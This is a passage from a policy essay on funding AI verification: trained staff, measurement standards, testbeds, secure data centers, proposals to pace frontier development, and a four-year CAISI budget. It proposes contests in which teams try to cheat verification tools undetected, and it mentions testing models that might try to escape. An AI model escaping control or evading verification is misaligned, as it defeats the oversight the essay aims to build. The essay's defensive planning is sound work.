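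A government that thinks an agreement is unlikely should pay for designs and prototypes but not for a full installation, and should reconsider if serious negotiations begin. The designs have to come first whether or not it expects an agreement, because engineers can't do several years of work in the few weeks after a crisis.

### Which investments last

IFP looks for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger turns out to be small. That is also a sensible test for verification spending, as is whether the investment would still be useful if AI hardware changed. The table ranks five kinds of investment by how well they would hold their value. The order is a judgment, and a particular project could easily do better or worse than its category.

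| Investment | Use if no agreement comes | Main way to lose the money |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Testing models and investigating incidents | Companies hire them away |
| Measurement standards | Comparing developers' reports | Models outgrow the tests |
| Testbeds | Security research | The chips get old |
| Monitoring hardware that fits existing sites | Detecting smuggling or theft | New racks need new designs |
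| Large fixed installations | Running sensitive government models | The building is the wrong size or design |

Trained staff are the first priority for investment because they can move to different work. An engineer who knows how to check a training run could investigate a breach next year or advise negotiators in ten years. Junior staff also become experts through the work, if senior staff have time to teach them.

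IFP expects tests of dangerous capabilities to last "many years" before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for a test with a fixed set of questions, because a new model may answer all of them correctly. Measurement standards for counting chips, recording training runs or reporting incidents should last longer, because inspectors will still need companies to define terms like "chip-hour" the same way as the hardware changes.

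**Testbeds** are computer clusters on which engineers can try out verification tools and attack them. IFP proposes a contest in which several teams would each get a cluster of under one megawatt, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that someone else cheated. The contest would produce evidence of how often the tools fail, which the field badly lacks. Eight of the racks in the worked estimate would use about a megawatt and cost $24 million, so equipping four teams at that size could cost nearly $100 million. Donated or older chips would lower the cost, and the owners could use the chips for other work afterward.

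Hardware that fits existing data centers is riskier, because its design depends on the racks and cables around it. A government could pay for a few working units and the drawings without ordering enough for 50 sites. It could also ask builders to leave space and power for monitoring equipment. That space and power would remain useful even if the equipment changed.

Large installations come last, but a small one may still be worth building. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a trial data center secure enough to protect model weights from foreign intelligence agencies. A full-scale version would cost $277 million to $345 million. The government could use the trial center for classified work or for testing models that might try to escape, even if no treaty required such a facility. It would also show whether the design works before anyone pays for the full-scale version.

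### Proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In this kind of development, AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI. The signatories didn't ask for an immediate pause. As IFP notes, the letter gives little specific evidence for its claims about the danger, and "pacing" could describe many different policies.

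IFP would set risk thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, developers would have an incentive to move staff and compute into safety work or useful products. Progress could still be faster than it is today. This is a reasonable way to prepare while people disagree about the danger, but it depends on the same staff and measurements, because somebody has to be able to tell when a threshold has been crossed.

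Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models, places evaluators inside the companies and lets the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to find problems, provided there are enough evaluators to finish in 90 days. At its present size, CAISI would struggle to evaluate models from several companies at once in that time.

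Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The worry is reasonable. If testing costs $20 million per model, a company with a $10 billion budget can easily pay, but a startup with $50 million may give up. Evaluators who work inside a company may also want a job there later.

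A law could exempt small developers, and the proposed wait would mostly affect the companies with the strongest models. That makes the plan less obviously self-serving, though the leading companies would still have much influence over which tests are acceptable. Sacks's objection is much weaker against public research. If NIST publishes a method for checking training runs, a startup can use it for free. The objection may apply more to IFP's proposed verification consortium, because CAISI would lead it together with industry. Outside researchers should be able to use the consortium's testbeds and publish the failures they find.

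### Rules that come too early

A rule can also backfire if it binds only one country. Gan simulates a rule that makes the leading country do its research with an older model, similar to the wait Amodei proposes. The rule reduces the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent. But if the other country keeps racing, the worldwide chance of one rises from 80 to 87 percent. The delay comes late in development, when the models are most dangerous, and gives the less careful country time to catch up.

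Other rules do better in the same simulation. Requiring the leader to move compute from customers to safety research, until safety research has 25 percent of the total, lowers the worldwide risk to 57 percent without slowing the leader down. Also limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute lowers the risk to 41 percent. These numbers depend on the scenario's very high starting risk and on the assumption that the danger ends when one country finishes. They still show that a rule's design matters, and that a rule that looks safe for one company may not be safe for the world.

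Governments can reduce the risk of writing rules too early by testing them on a small scale, giving them expiry dates and letting a technical body update their thresholds. They should be more cautious about rules that require a particular chip or sensor, because companies would have to keep buying it even after engineers had found something better.

### How fast the money can grow

The shortage of verification specialists limits how much money can be spent usefully. Even if the field of about 50 people grew by half every year, it would take four years to pass 200. A government that tried to spend several hundred million dollars on verification research next year would mostly raise those 50 people's salaries or buy hardware that no one had time to use.

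CAISI has problems that money won't fix. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and that its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Good researchers may not want to join a center that can't publish, and foreign governments may not trust its results if they think the White House controls them. Congress should settle the center's leadership and independence at the same time as its budget.

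Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). The table shows how a budget could grow with the supply of staff. It assumes that CAISI's budget reaches IFP's $84 million in the third year. It also assumes that each verification researcher costs $500,000, and that the number of these researchers grows by half every year, up to 200.

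| Year | CAISI (millions) | Verification researchers (millions) | Facilities (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28 | $38 | $50 for a testbed | $116 |
| 2 | $50 | $56 | $50 for a trial secure data center | $156 |
| 3 | $84 | $84 | – | $168 |
| 4 | $84 | $100 | – | $184 |

The total is $624 million over four years. The first year's cost would be 0.02 percent of what companies are investing in AI in the United States in 2026, and far below Jones's 1 percent of GDP a year, but there is no list of projects that could use that much. At $10 million per statistical life, the program would pay for itself if it reduced each American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by about one in 5 million.

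The researchers would do about 550 person-years of work over the four years. The worked estimate allowed 400 person-years for re-running samples of training and for the trusted data center, so both might be ready by the end. Congress could make each year's funding depend on results. If the testbed teams kept cheating without getting caught, the government should pay for better designs before it equips any real data centers.
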